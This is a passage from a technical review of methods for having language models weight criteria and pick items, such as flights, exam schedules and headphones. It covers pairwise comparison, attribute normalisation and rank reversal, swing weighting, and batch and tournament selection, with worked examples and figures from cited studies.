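Asking directly for numbers, as LISTEN-U does on its first call, was barely better than ignoring importance, and on two of the six benchmarks it was worse. Separate comparisons did best, though by a small margin, and Yang and colleagues chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark. Each round of comparisons also takes K(K − 1) calls for K criteria, which is 110 calls for the eleven exam measures, or 220 if the model has to reconsider. The criteria in this study describe good answers in general, so the results may not carry over to one student's taste in headphones. LISTEN-U can also improve its first weights by having the model look at a winner, a step that the direct method in this test didn't include.

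Models don't always give consistent comparisons. In *Doc2AHP*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models compare criteria for choosing a family hotel, with five runs for each. When a single model filled in the matrices, 71% of those from Llama 3.1 8B passed the 0.1 limit, compared with 87% from the 70B version and 89% from GPT-5.2. One matrix from the 70B model had a consistency ratio of 1.39, well above that of an average random matrix.

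Their own system combines the answers of several agents, then uses a program to search for the weights whose ratios are closest to those answers. All its matrices passed the consistency check. But a program can make any set of answers consistent, including answers that contain no usable preference. If the traveller's preferences go round in the circle described above, the closest consistent weights are one third each, which gives a consistency ratio of zero but no information about what the traveller cares about.

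The repair did appear to help with rankings. On the family-hotel task, which has a shortlist of 20, removing the repair lowered the score for the top five places (1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.993 to 0.977. Wu and colleagues took the correct order from quality levels in a hotel dataset and did not compare the system's weights with an expert's.

### Comparison with human judgments

*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) examines human judgments more closely than the other studies do. Pairs of law Master's students answered legal questions using the analytic hierarchy process, by choosing criteria, comparing them and scoring the possible answers. Four small models then answered 60 of the questions. The table shows how often the models were right with an ordinary prompt, with one prompt describing the whole process, and with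 a prompt for each of three steps.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Whole process in one prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three separate steps | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Only GPT-4o-mini improved, by three questions out of 60, and only with the single prompt. The other models mostly did worse, in some cases much worse. All four are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may follow the steps more reliably.

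With the single prompt, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students' own answers 80% of the time, and the other three models agreed between 48% and 69% of the time. Han and colleagues report no result for the ordinary prompt on this measure, so it is unclear whether the process brought the models closer to the students.

Criteria closer to the students' did not always lead to better decisions. Another language model judged which method's criteria were most like the students'. For GPT-4o-mini, the judge chose the three-step version on 40 of 75 questions and the single prompt on 13, even though the single prompt led to more right answers. Han and colleagues did not compare the models' weights with the students', which would be the most direct test of a method for producing weights.

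Such a comparison would need reliable human weights, which were hard to get. Han and colleagues had to discard 12 of the students' 20 sets of judgments because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent, even though the students had practised on 450 questions under a specialist's guidance. In one example matrix they print, a pair of students rated a passage's subject five times as important as its precision, and its precision five times as important as the consistency of its vocabulary, but its subject only seven times as important as that consistency. The matrix has a consistency ratio of about 0.16, which is over the limit.

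## Putting attributes on a common scale

A program can add a flight's price to its duration, but the sum is meaningless and the ranking depends on the units. Suppose flight A costs $200 and takes 6 hours, B costs $260 and takes 4 hours, C costs $300 and takes 3 hours, and the lowest total wins. With duration in hours, the totals are 206, 264 and 303, so A comes first. With duration in minutes, they are 560, 500 and 480, so C comes first. Adding the raw numbers values an hour at $1 in the first case and $60 in the second, and the traveller chose neither value.

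A weight with units avoids this problem. If an hour is worth $35 to the traveller, the program can multiply the hours by 35 and add the result to the price. But weights such as 0.6 for price and 0.4 for duration have no units, so the program has to normalise the attributes, which means removing their units.

### Two formulas

LISTEN-U rescales each numerical attribute to run from 0 to 1. The usual formula subtracts the lowest value in the set and divides by the range:

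x̃ = (x − min) / (max − min)

When lower values are better, as with price, the program can reverse the scale:

x̃ = (max − x) / (max − min)

A negative weight on the unreversed value gives the same ranking. Either convention works, as long as the program and the model use the same one. If the program reverses price and the model also gives it a negative weight, high prices raise a flight's score.

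The other common method is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the attribute's mean across the set and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. A z-score of 2 means the value is two standard deviations above the mean. When lower values are better, the program changes the z-score's sign.

With the reversed 0-to-1 formula and weights of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on duration, the three flights score as follows:

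| Flight | Price, rescaled | Duration, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($200, 6 hours) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B ($260, 4 hours) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| C ($300, 3 hours) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A has the higher score. An hour is a third of the duration range, so saving one adds 0.4/3, or about 0.133, to the score. A dollar is a hundredth of the price range, so saving one adds 0.006. With these weights, an hour is therefore worth about $22, and A is the right choice for anyone who values an hour at less than $30.

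### One expensive flight

Now suppose the search also returns flight D, which costs $1,000 and takes 6 hours. Nobody would choose it, since A takes just as long for $200. But D stretches the price range from $100 to $800, and the scores change:

| Flight | Price, rescaled | Duration, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($200, 6 hours) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B ($260, 4 hours) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
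| C ($300, 3 hours) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| D ($1,000, 6 hours) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

C now wins, although the weights are the same. Next to a $1,000 fare, the $100 between A and C looks small. The implied value of an hour is

v = (weight on duration / weight on price) × (price range / duration range)

and it has risen from about $22 to $178. D's exact price matters too. At $320 it would leave A in first place, at $350 it would make B the winner, and above $380 it makes C the winner.

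Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) lists five types. In one, adding an irrelevant option changes the order of the options. In another, replacing a losing option with a worse one changes the winner. Flight D can cause both.

Removing every item that is not Pareto-optimal before rescaling eliminates D, the $1,000 flight. But if D took 2.9 hours, it would be the fastest of the four and would not be removed. The scores for A, B and C would then be 0.60, 0.81 and 0.91, and C would still win. LISTEN's exam problem contains only Pareto-optimal schedules, but some of them could be extreme on one measure and stretch its range in the same way.

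Applying the user's hard constraints first would help more. A $400 limit removes the expensive flight whether it takes 6 hours or 2.9. Another remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without looking at the set, for example at $150 and $400 for price and at 2 and 8 hours for duration. Each flight's score then depends only on its own price and duration, so adding other flights cannot change the order of A, B and C. *PEJWAK* (Edalatpanah, 2026), a paper on scoring formulas, also identifies the normalisation step as the source of reversals that occur when the set changes.

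A single outlier affects z-scores less than 0-to-1 scores in a long list, but almost as much in a short one. With equal weights, an hour is worth about $33 under both formulas for the original three flights. Adding D raises this to $267 with the 0-to-1 formula and $250 with z-scores. If the list held 300 copies of each original flight, adding D would still give $267 with the 0-to-1 formula, which uses only the lowest and highest values, but about $38 with z-scores.

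### Weights and ranges

A statement such as "price matters more to me than duration" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify how large a price difference the traveller is comparing with how large a time difference. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, warns analysts not to set weights by importance alone. It gives the example of a family buying a car, for whom safety is very important. If the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because it does little to distinguish the options.

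The guidance recommends swing weighting, in which the user judges the ranges directly. The user gives 100 points to the attribute whose swing from the worst value in the set to the best matters most to them. They then score the swing on every other attribute relative to that one, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50 points.

For the original three flights, the traveller compares a price cut from $300 to $200 with a time saving from 6 hours to 3. If they value an hour at $35, the time saving is worth $105, so duration gets 100 points and price gets 95. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.51 for duration and 0.49 for price, and B wins, as it should at $35 an hour. Adding D to the list increases the price swing to $800. Price then gets 100 points and duration 13, so the weights become 0.88 for price and 0.12 for duration, and B wins again.

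### How people adjust their weights

This works only if people change their weights when the ranges change, and experiments show that they change them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found smaller adjustments than the theory requires with both methods they tested. Their range sensitivity index is 0 when a person leaves the weights unchanged and 1 when the person adjusts them fully. When flight D joins the list, a traveller with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0 by keeping them and 1 by changing them to about 0.92 and 0.08, which keeps the value of an hour at $22. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the average index in their study was 0.34.

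The way the question is asked makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives these values for the index:

| Method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Rating each attribute's importance directly | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Judging trade-offs between attributes | 0.63 to 0.78 |

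In the analytic hierarchy process, people also compare criteria, but mostly in terms of importance. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports an experiment in which the resulting weights, like directly rated ones, were significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing or trade-off weights. The consistency checks discussed in the previous section don't protect against this error, because a traveller can compare criteria with perfect consistency and still have the wrong ranges in mind.

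Monat's own example shows how much this can matter. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price, and the Cavalier is the worst or joint worst. On scales that run from 0 to 10 across these three cars, Monat's weights give the following scores:

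| Weights | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adjusted for range | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partly adjusted (index of 0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fully adjusted | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Even if the buyer's weights are as sensitive as Fischer found with swing weighting, the buyer ends up with the worst car to save $200. Monat designed the example to produce this result, and acknowledges that under-adjusted weights don't change the winner in many decisions. The risk of picking the wrong option is greatest when an attribute has a high weight and the options barely differ on it.

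Monat prefers to adjust the scales rather than people's importance weights. The buyer chooses the ends of each scale from experience, a method that the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) also describes. For televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, a scale based on these prices gives the cheapest 10 and the most expensive 0. If the scale instead runs from $4,000, which the buyer considers excellent, to $6,000, which the buyer considers terrible, the televisions score 4.75, 4.63 and 4.00, which better reflects how little their prices differ. The buyer still has to choose weights that suit these scales, but doesn't have to revise the weights or the scales whenever the list changes.

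### Does the model know the ranges?

It makes sense to show the model the original values, as LISTEN-U does, because a model has learned a lot about flight prices and very little about what a rescaled price of 0.88 means. Adding flight D changes flight C's rescaled price from 0 to 0.88, even though C's fare is still $300.

The model's weights apply to the rescaled values, which depend on ranges that the model may not know. The prompts that Jovine and colleagues print don't give the lowest and highest values in the set, and the first call shows no items. Unless another part of the prompt supplies the ranges, the model has no basis for choosing different first weights when fares run from $200 to $300 than when they run from $200 to $1,000, so its range sensitivity on that call would be zero, however capable it is.

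Later calls give the model some indirect information, since they include the item that wins under each set of weights. But a wide range can make the right weights hard to find. If the two weights sum to 1, B wins among the original three flights when the weight on duration is between about 0.47 and 0.55. With D in the list, B wins only when that weight is between about 0.10 and 0.13. A model that changes its weights in steps of 0.1 would find B at 0.5 in the first case. In the second case, it would go from A at 0.1 to C at 0.2 and skip B.

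No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. A simple test would be to state the ranges in the prompt, vary them while keeping the user's request the same, and compare the weights.

The closest studies measure other things. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price reduced the share of premium choices by an average of 15 percentage points. But with only two options, changing one price also changes the range of prices, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of range. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the scale on which models score texts. With Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, changing the scale's range moved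 19.1% of texts into a different category at the lowest reasoning level and 22.0% at the highest. This suggests that the weights a model assigns to attributes might also depend on whether the prompt asks for numbers from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 10, a separate problem from the range of prices.

Adding the ranges to LISTEN-U's prompt would take only a few words per attribute. The experiments with people suggest that this may not be enough if the model still has to judge importance. The model could instead estimate how many dollars the traveller would pay to save an hour, and the program could calculate the weights from that estimate and the ranges. The model might still misjudge the traveller, but an expensive flight in the set could no longer change the value placed on the traveller's time.

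### Turning categories into numbers

One way to include categories in the formula is one-hot coding. The preprint uses a separate column for each airline, with a 1 for options on that airline and a 0 for all others, so each airline has its own weight.

The alternative is to number the categories, as one of LISTEN's headphone prompts does. If in-ear headphones are 1, on-ear 2 and over-ear 3, these become 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling. With a single weight, on-ear headphones always score halfway between the other two, so no weight can represent a student who likes them best. A positive weight works for a student who prefers over-ear headphones, but only because that type happens to have the highest number.

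Numbering the categories of an attribute is harmless when there are two, such as having a microphone or not. It also makes some sense for water resistance, where higher ratings mean stronger protection, although each step up in rating then adds the same amount to the score in a linear formula.

One-hot coding doesn't remove the dependence on ranges. Suppose the traveller's preferred airline has a weight of 0.05 and price has a weight of 0.6. With the original three fares, flying with that airline is worth about $8, but adding flight D to the list raises that to $67.

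### Equal weights

Jovine and colleagues compare LISTEN with a baseline that doesn't use a language model. The baseline converts every numerical attribute to a z-score, changes the sign where lower is better, and picks the item with the highest average. It doesn't use categories or free text. On the original three flights, it picks B, whose average is 0.05, compared with −0.02 for A and −0.03 for C.

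The baseline uses the user's preferences only to set the direction of each attribute. The student shopping for headphones says that driver size and Bluetooth version don't matter, but the baseline gives them the same weight as battery life. Some attributes don't have a fixed direction. The Chicago traveller wants to leave after 3:30 pm on Friday, or as early as possible on Saturday, so neither "earlier is better" nor "later is better" describes the request.

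Weighting every column equally can also give too much weight to a concern that several columns measure. The exam data include the total number of back-to-back exams as well as the two types that make up the total. If all three columns are included in the average, back-to-back exams count twice.

Even so, equal weights can work well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that people are good at choosing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In studies that predicted outcomes such as students' grades, adding up standardised factors with equal weights was often more accurate than expert judgment. It could even beat weights fitted to data, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

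This is partly because, if two standardised attributes are uncorrelated, scores that weight them 0.6 and 0.4 have a correlation of 0.98 with equally weighted scores. The correlation is higher if the attributes tend to be good or bad together. In both cases, precise weights make little difference to the overall ranking.

Equal weights work less well for choosing from a Pareto-optimal set, because items that are good on one attribute are often bad on another. Suppose two attributes, both scored so that higher is better, have a correlation of −0.9. The correlation between scores from equal weights and scores from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then falls to 0.75. For flights A, B and C, the attributes have a correlation of −0.997, and the correlation between the scores is only about 0.2. On z-scores, A ranks first with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but B ranks first with equal weights. Dawes's examples also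 concerned predictions across many cases, whereas LISTEN has to identify the single best item.

More recent evidence suggests that rough differences in weight can be enough to improve on equal weights. The pairwise method that Yang and colleagues tested assumes that the more important criterion in each pair matters more by a fixed ratio. When two additional models made the comparisons, every tested ratio of 2 or more beat equal weights on all four benchmarks, and accuracy was stable for ratios above 2. But their criteria are yes-or-no questions, so each has the same two possible values. With fares and flight times, a model can rank the attributes correctly by importance and still misjudge how much extra fare a shorter flight is worth.

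## Asking the model to choose from batches, pairs and tournaments

A model can also choose between items directly, without producing weights. The prompt contains the traveller's request and several flights, and the model answers with the flight it predicts the traveller would like best. The program does no arithmetic on the attributes, so it doesn't need to normalise them. The model can pick the $260 flight that takes 4.5 hours, which no linear formula in price and time can select, and it can reject a pair of headphones because the description mentions a stiff headband. But the model has to read every item it considers, so a longer list takes more calls or longer prompts.

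### Four ways to ask

In pointwise selection, the model scores each flight separately, perhaps with a whole number from 1 to 10, and the program returns the flight with the highest score. Ties are common. If a model scores the 4,938 exam schedules this way, at least 494 of them must share a score. *ListK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026), a paper on ranking database records with LLMs, adds that models are often unreliable at giving such scores when they aren't shown examples.

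In pairwise selection, the model compares two items and picks the better one. In listwise selection, it ranks a whole list. In what *JointRank* (2025) calls setwise selection, the model is given a batch of items and names only the best one. LISTEN-T uses this method.

The table shows how many calls each approach needs to cover every item in LISTEN's four test sets. In a knock-out, the model chooses among the winners of each round until one item is left.

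| Method | Exam schedules | Chicago flights | Ithaca flights | Headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each item | 4,938 | 903 | 216 | 77 |
| Compare every pair once | 12,189,453 | 407,253 | 23,220 | 2,926 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 24,378,906 | 814,506 | 46,440 | 5,852 |
| Knock-out in pairs | 4,937 | 902 | 215 | 76 |
| Knock-out in batches of 32 | 160 | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

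Asking in both orders guards against position effects, in which the model's choice depends on where an item stands in the prompt.

The knock-out figures follow from counting eliminations. A call with k items eliminates at most k − 1 of them, and finding a single winner means eliminating N − 1, so the search needs at least (N − 1)/(k − 1) calls, rounded up. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) proves that its ranking method never needs more calls than this to find the best item, provided the model's answers are consistent. The paper illustrates the general problem with a puzzle about 25 horses that can race five at a time. By this formula, finding the fastest horse takes six races (five heats and a final), while finding the three fastest takes seven.

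For short lists, comparing every pair can be a waste of money. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) reports a test with 15 items. Ranking the whole list in one call cost $0.02 and took under two minutes, and the result had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference ranking. Comparing every pair took 105 calls, which cost $0.47 and took 42 minutes, and the correlation was 0.85.

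Accuracy falls as a single prompt lists more candidates. Lin and colleagues found that as the list grew, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in the right answer dropped sharply, while its confidence in the wrong ones stayed fairly steady. With 160 candidates, having the model choose in stages from small groups raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both the general-knowledge and the medical questions. Combining its answers to several shuffled copies of the full list helped about as much. Both methods need more model calls than a single prompt.

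### LISTEN-T step by step

LISTEN-T has a budget of T calls and a batch size of B. It uses them as follows:

1. The program draws B items at random from the whole set, without repeating any item within the batch.
2. The model reads the user's request and the full description of each item in the batch, and names the best one.
3. The program draws a new batch from the whole set and asks again, until the model has judged T − 1 batches.
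4. The last call shows the model all the batch winners, and the program returns the one it picks.

In the algorithm that Jovine and colleagues print, the model's choices don't affect which items go into later batches, although they describe the sampling as adaptive. An item that lost in the first batch can return in the second, and some items may never appear.

The chance that the user's favourite appears is easy to work out. A batch contains it with probability B/N and misses it with probability 1 − B/N. The program draws the batches independently, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − B/N)^(T−1). The favourite therefore enters at least one batch with probability

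1 − (1 − B/N)^(T−1)

It also has to win. Suppose the model picks the favourite from a batch containing it with probability q, and picks it in the final with probability r. If these events are independent, LISTEN-T returns the favourite with probability

r × [1 − (1 − qB/N)^(T−1)]

The table uses B = 32 and T = 25, and sets both q and r to 0.9 in the last column.

| Test set | Average number of batches with the favourite | Chance it enters a batch | Chance LISTEN-T returns it |
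|---|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | 0.16 | 14% | 12% |
| Chicago to New York | 0.85 | 58% | 49% |
| Ithaca to Reston | 3.6 | 98% | 87% |
| Headphones | 10 | almost 100% | 90% |

In the exam problem, the 24 batches contain on average about 713 different schedules out of 4,938, so the registrar's favourite is usually not among them. Even a model with perfect judgment would therefore rarely return the favourite. It would still usually return an excellent schedule, because the best of 713 schedules drawn at random has an average rank of about 7 among the 4,938.

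A good LISTEN score is also easier to get than the 14% figure suggests, because any of the 11 schedules on the expert's list scores close to zero. At least one of them enters a batch in about 82% of runs. In the other 18%, even a perfect judge would have to return an unlisted schedule, which scores 0.50, so the best average score LISTEN-T could achieve on the exam problem with these settings is about 0.09.

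Drawing each batch from the whole set uses part of the budget on repeats. If the program instead drew 24 batches of Chicago flights with no overlap, they would contain 768 of the 903 itineraries. The favourite would be in one of them 85% of the time instead of 58%, and with the same 90% judge its chance of being the final pick would rise from 49% to 69%. The gain is negligible for the exam schedules, because 768 schedules are only 16% of that set.

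On the small sets, the best headphones appear in about ten batches, so the model can wrongly reject them in one and still pick them in another. The number of wins would also be useful, because headphones that won nine batches out of ten are probably a better pick than headphones that won their only batch. But the algorithm stores the winners as a set, which keeps only one copy of each item, so the final prompt doesn't include how often each one won.

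### Does the batch size matter?

Jovine and colleagues ran each combination of model, problem and batch size 40 times. In most cases, LISTEN-T's score barely changed with batch size. The clear exception was the problem of choosing flights from Ithaca to Reston, where larger batches improved the picks of both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

They explain this by concordance, which is highest for the Ithaca flights. High concordance suggests that simple scoring rules lead to the items the expert likes, and a model can apply such rules consistently. A larger batch is more likely to contain a top item, which the model is then likely to recognise. They argue that preferences in the other problems depend on hard constraints or non-linear trade-offs that the model applies less reliably, so seeing more candidates doesn't help.

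The coverage calculation gives this explanation some support. In the exam problem, reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 would lower the chance of including any listed schedule from 82% to 35%. With a perfect judge, the average score would get much worse, rising from 0.09 to 0.33. A flat curve suggests that the models often failed to pick listed schedules even when the batch contained them.

A simpler explanation for the flat headphone curve is that even batches of 8 would include the favourite 93% of the time, so larger batches can add little. Jovine and colleagues mention the size of the headphone set as a possible factor, but point out that the two largest sets also have flat curves despite having the most room for improvement. Their argument about concordance is harder to accept, because concordance values depend partly on how many random weights happen to have the right sign, and because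 the argument relies on one exception among four problems.

In LISTEN-T, a larger batch has two effects at once. It covers more of the set, and it makes each choice harder. A study of materials research separates them, because its tournament puts every candidate into a batch whatever the batch size. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, had five open models choose which material to test next, given the results of earlier tests. They counted how many choices a model needed to find the best material in the set. In one version, the model saw all the untested candidates in a single list. In the other, it picked winners from batches of 20, and the winners met in further rounds. These are the averages for two of the models:

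| Property to maximise | Candidates | Gemma 4 31B, whole list | Gemma 4 31B, batches | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whole list | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, batches | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magneto-optical effect) | 921 | 31 | 13 | 111 | 17 | 462 |
| Coercivity (resistance to demagnetisation) | 921 | 210 | 390 | 236 | 242 | 448 |
| Strength of steel | 312 | 44 | 78 | 88 | 33 | 159 |
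| Electrostrain (stretching in an electric field) | 81 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 40 |

Using batches more than halved the number of choices for Kerr rotation, but nearly doubled it for Gemma on coercivity and steel. Batches helped DeepSeek on steel, probably because it almost never chose anything beyond the first 100 positions when given the whole list. No batch size worked well on every task. For most models, larger batches helped with steel and hurt with Kerr rotation.

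These models were choosing experiments, and each result informed the next choice, so the figures don't apply directly to a traveller who wants one flight. But they show that the best batch size can depend on the task, even when the batches cover every candidate. Each choice from 920 untested candidates takes about 50 calls in batches of 20, compared with one call for the whole list.

Agrawal and colleagues found that smaller batches worked slightly better in document search. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, batches of 10 scored 56.7 and batches of 20 scored 56.2 on a 100-point measure of how well the top ten documents are ordered. The larger batches also led to more circular judgments, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

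### From pairwise answers to a ranking with ties

In a 2025 study, Karnysheva and colleagues compared five ways of getting preferences from a model. The setting is a car's voice assistant that has information about the destination, the weather and the objects in the car, and has to pick the object that matters most. The study covers 40 personal objects and 23 contexts, such as driving to a park in the rain. The models, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, date from 2023.

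Ties matter in this application because an assistant that always ranks one option above another cannot represent a driver who is equally happy with both. For example, if it is raining and the driver has packed a raincoat, a reminder about the umbrella is unnecessary because the driver would be just as happy with either.

Their main method compares every pair of objects in both orders. If the model chooses the umbrella over the laptop both times, the program records a strict preference. If the two answers conflict, or the model answers "none", it records a tie. Each object then gets one point for every object it beats and half a point for every tie:

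score(x) = wins + 0.5 × ties

Suppose that, among the three original flights, the model prefers B to A and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever of A and C is listed first. B wins with a score of 2, and A and C tie at 0.5 each. The rule also handles circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three flights tie at 1.

A second method makes ties more readily. It ties two objects if a chain of "at least as good" judgments leads from each to the other. This also removes circles, but one stray answer can tie every object. Suppose the model ranks five flights consistently from best to worst, except that it gives conflicting answers when comparing the best with the worst, so the program records a tie between those two. A chain then leads from every flight to every other, and the method ties all five.

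Of the other three methods, one uses the raw pairwise answers without repair, one scores each object separately, and one has the model rank all 40 objects at once.

### Two measures of alignment

Karnysheva and colleagues measure partial alignment as the share of the user's strict preferences that the method keeps. A tie counts as a failure if the user has a strict preference, but a strict preference where the user is indifferent costs nothing. They measure full alignment as a distance, where lower is better:

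distance = reversed pairs + 0.5 × mismatched ties

In a reversed pair, the user prefers one option and the method prefers the other. In a mismatched tie, either the user or the method is indifferent between the two options, but not both.

Their rainy-day example shows the difference. The user is equally happy with an umbrella or a raincoat, would accept a jacket as second best, and considers a laptop and keys equally useless. That makes eight strict preferences and two ties. A method that ranks the objects raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys keeps all eight strict preferences but breaks both ties, so its distance is 1. A method that only separates the umbrella and raincoat from everything else keeps both ties but only six of the eight strict preferences, because it ties the jacket with the laptop and the keys. Its distance is also 1.

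The table gives the average share of strict preferences kept. Where the model gave a valid answer in fewer than all 23 contexts, that number is in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise scoring | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise grouping by chains | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Raw pairwise answers | 0.80 (21) | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Score each object | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
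| Rank the whole list | 0.94 (7) | 0.83 (2) | none valid |

Pairwise scoring did best among the methods that gave a valid answer every time. GPT-4's whole-list rankings got a better score, 0.94, but only on 7 of the 23 contexts. In the other 16, its output did not meet the required format, often because it left objects out. Format errors are less of a problem for LISTEN-T, because its model only has to return one letter. Current models are also much better at following a format.

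On full alignment, grouping by chains had the best distance with all three models. With GPT-4 its distance was 171, against 192 for separate scores and 242 for pairwise scoring. This result is misleading for anyone who needs to pick an item, because a method can do well by declaring nearly everything equal. The distance adds only half a point for a mismatched tie, and this user's preferences include many ties. With Llama 2, grouping by chains produced an average of 1.04 groups, so it tied all 40 objects in almost every context, yet its distance was 177, only slightly worse than GPT-4's.

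The share of strict preferences kept is the more useful measure for picking one flight, but it counts a preference between two bad options as heavily as one between the two best. A method could keep 85% of strict preferences and still put the wrong item first. Karnysheva and colleagues also used a single model user and reported results for the prompt wordings that scored best, so their figures are probably somewhat too high. Asking about each pair in both orders also takes many calls, 1,560 per context for 40 objects.

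### Tournaments that allow for mistakes

A knock-out takes little compute because each item is eliminated after one loss, but this also means that one wrong answer can eliminate the favourite. Suppose the model picks the favourite 90% of the time when it is present. In batches of 32, the favourite exam schedule has to win three rounds, so it survives with probability 0.9³, or 73%. In pairs, it may have to win 13 rounds, which lowers the probability to 25%. Choosing between two schedules is easier than choosing among 32, but the model would have to be right about 97.6% of the time in pairs to match the larger batches.

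One remedy is to keep more than one item from each batch, so that a favourite that comes second can still be picked. Shin and colleagues use this as a filter. The program shuffles the items into small batches, the model ranks each batch, and a fixed number from each go on to a more careful stage.

A tournament can also use several judges for each match. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses this method to choose among a model's candidate answers to a question. Each judge compares two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advances. This would work less well for flights. If one judge looks at price, one at duration and one at stops, a flight that is $1 cheaper and 5 minutes faster would beat one with two fewer stops. Majority votes can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the winner depends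 on which options are compared first.

Adaptive tournaments use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. If flight B has beaten A, and C has beaten B, comparing A with C would probably reveal little, so it is more useful to compare C with another strong contender. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on lists of 100 documents, using the older open model Flan-T5-XL to find and order the best ten. With 300 calls to the model and each pair shown in both orders, the adaptive method scored 66.1 out of 100 and the best sorting method scored 56.4.

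They also tried asking about each pair only once, with the two documents in random order. Any preference for the first position then favours each document about equally often, and the same number of calls covers twice as many pairs. With this change, the adaptive method reached 68.0 after 250 calls.

Adaptive selection was not always better. With 100 or 150 calls and each pair shown in both orders, the adaptive method had barely started and scored 30.1, while the best sorting method scored 55.9. With 500 calls, sorting narrowly overtook it. In a wider set of tests without a fixed budget, one sorting method averaged 60.4 with 941 calls per task, while the adaptive method averaged 56.8 with 232. A budget of 25 calls, like LISTEN-T's, would be far too small for the pairwise version on a list this long.

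Adaptive batches get more information from each call. A full ranking of 32 items gives 496 pairwise results, whereas naming only the winner gives 31. Agrawal and colleagues keep all of these results and combine them across rankings. If one ranking puts A above B and another puts B above C, the program infers that A is above C without asking the model. It then builds the next batch mainly from the items with the fewest known losses. With GPT-4.1, this method scored 56.7 for the top ten documents and used about 42,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per search, while comparing pairs scored 56.9 and used 315,000.

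These inferences assume that the model's answers are correct. Agrawal and colleagues note that one wrong result can, in principle, turn a long chain of correct ones into a cycle, which their program treats as a tie. They rarely saw this with capable models. When the goal is a single winner, full rankings can't reduce the minimum number of calls, because each call still eliminates at most k − 1 items. A traveller who wants one flight would mainly use them to check earlier answers.

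*LLM-Driven Active Listwise Tournaments for Portfolio Selection in Large Asset Universes* takes mistakes into account with a statistical model. GPT-4o-mini ranks small groups of stocks, and a Plackett–Luce model turns the rankings into one utility per stock. This model assumes that stock i comes first in a group with probability

P(i first) = e^(uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ)

where u is a stock's utility and the sum runs over the whole group. The same formula gives the chance of coming second among the rest, and so on down the list. If three stocks have values of e^u of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest comes first with probability 4/7, and the full order 4, 2, 1 has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. A surprising result therefore lowers a stock's utility without eliminating it. The program fits the utilities to all the rankings so far and then asks about the group that it expects to be most informative.

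The paper reports that a portfolio of the top 10% of stocks had annualised returns 55.2% higher than the S&P 500's in a period after the model's training data ended. Stock returns depend partly on luck, and they measure whether the model predicted the market, not whether it understood what an investor wanted. The method would work just as well with flights, because it only needs a model that can rank a small group. Unlike LISTEN-U, it would give the 4.5-hour flight its own utility, which could be the highest in the set.

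## What choice experiments show about the model's own trade-offs

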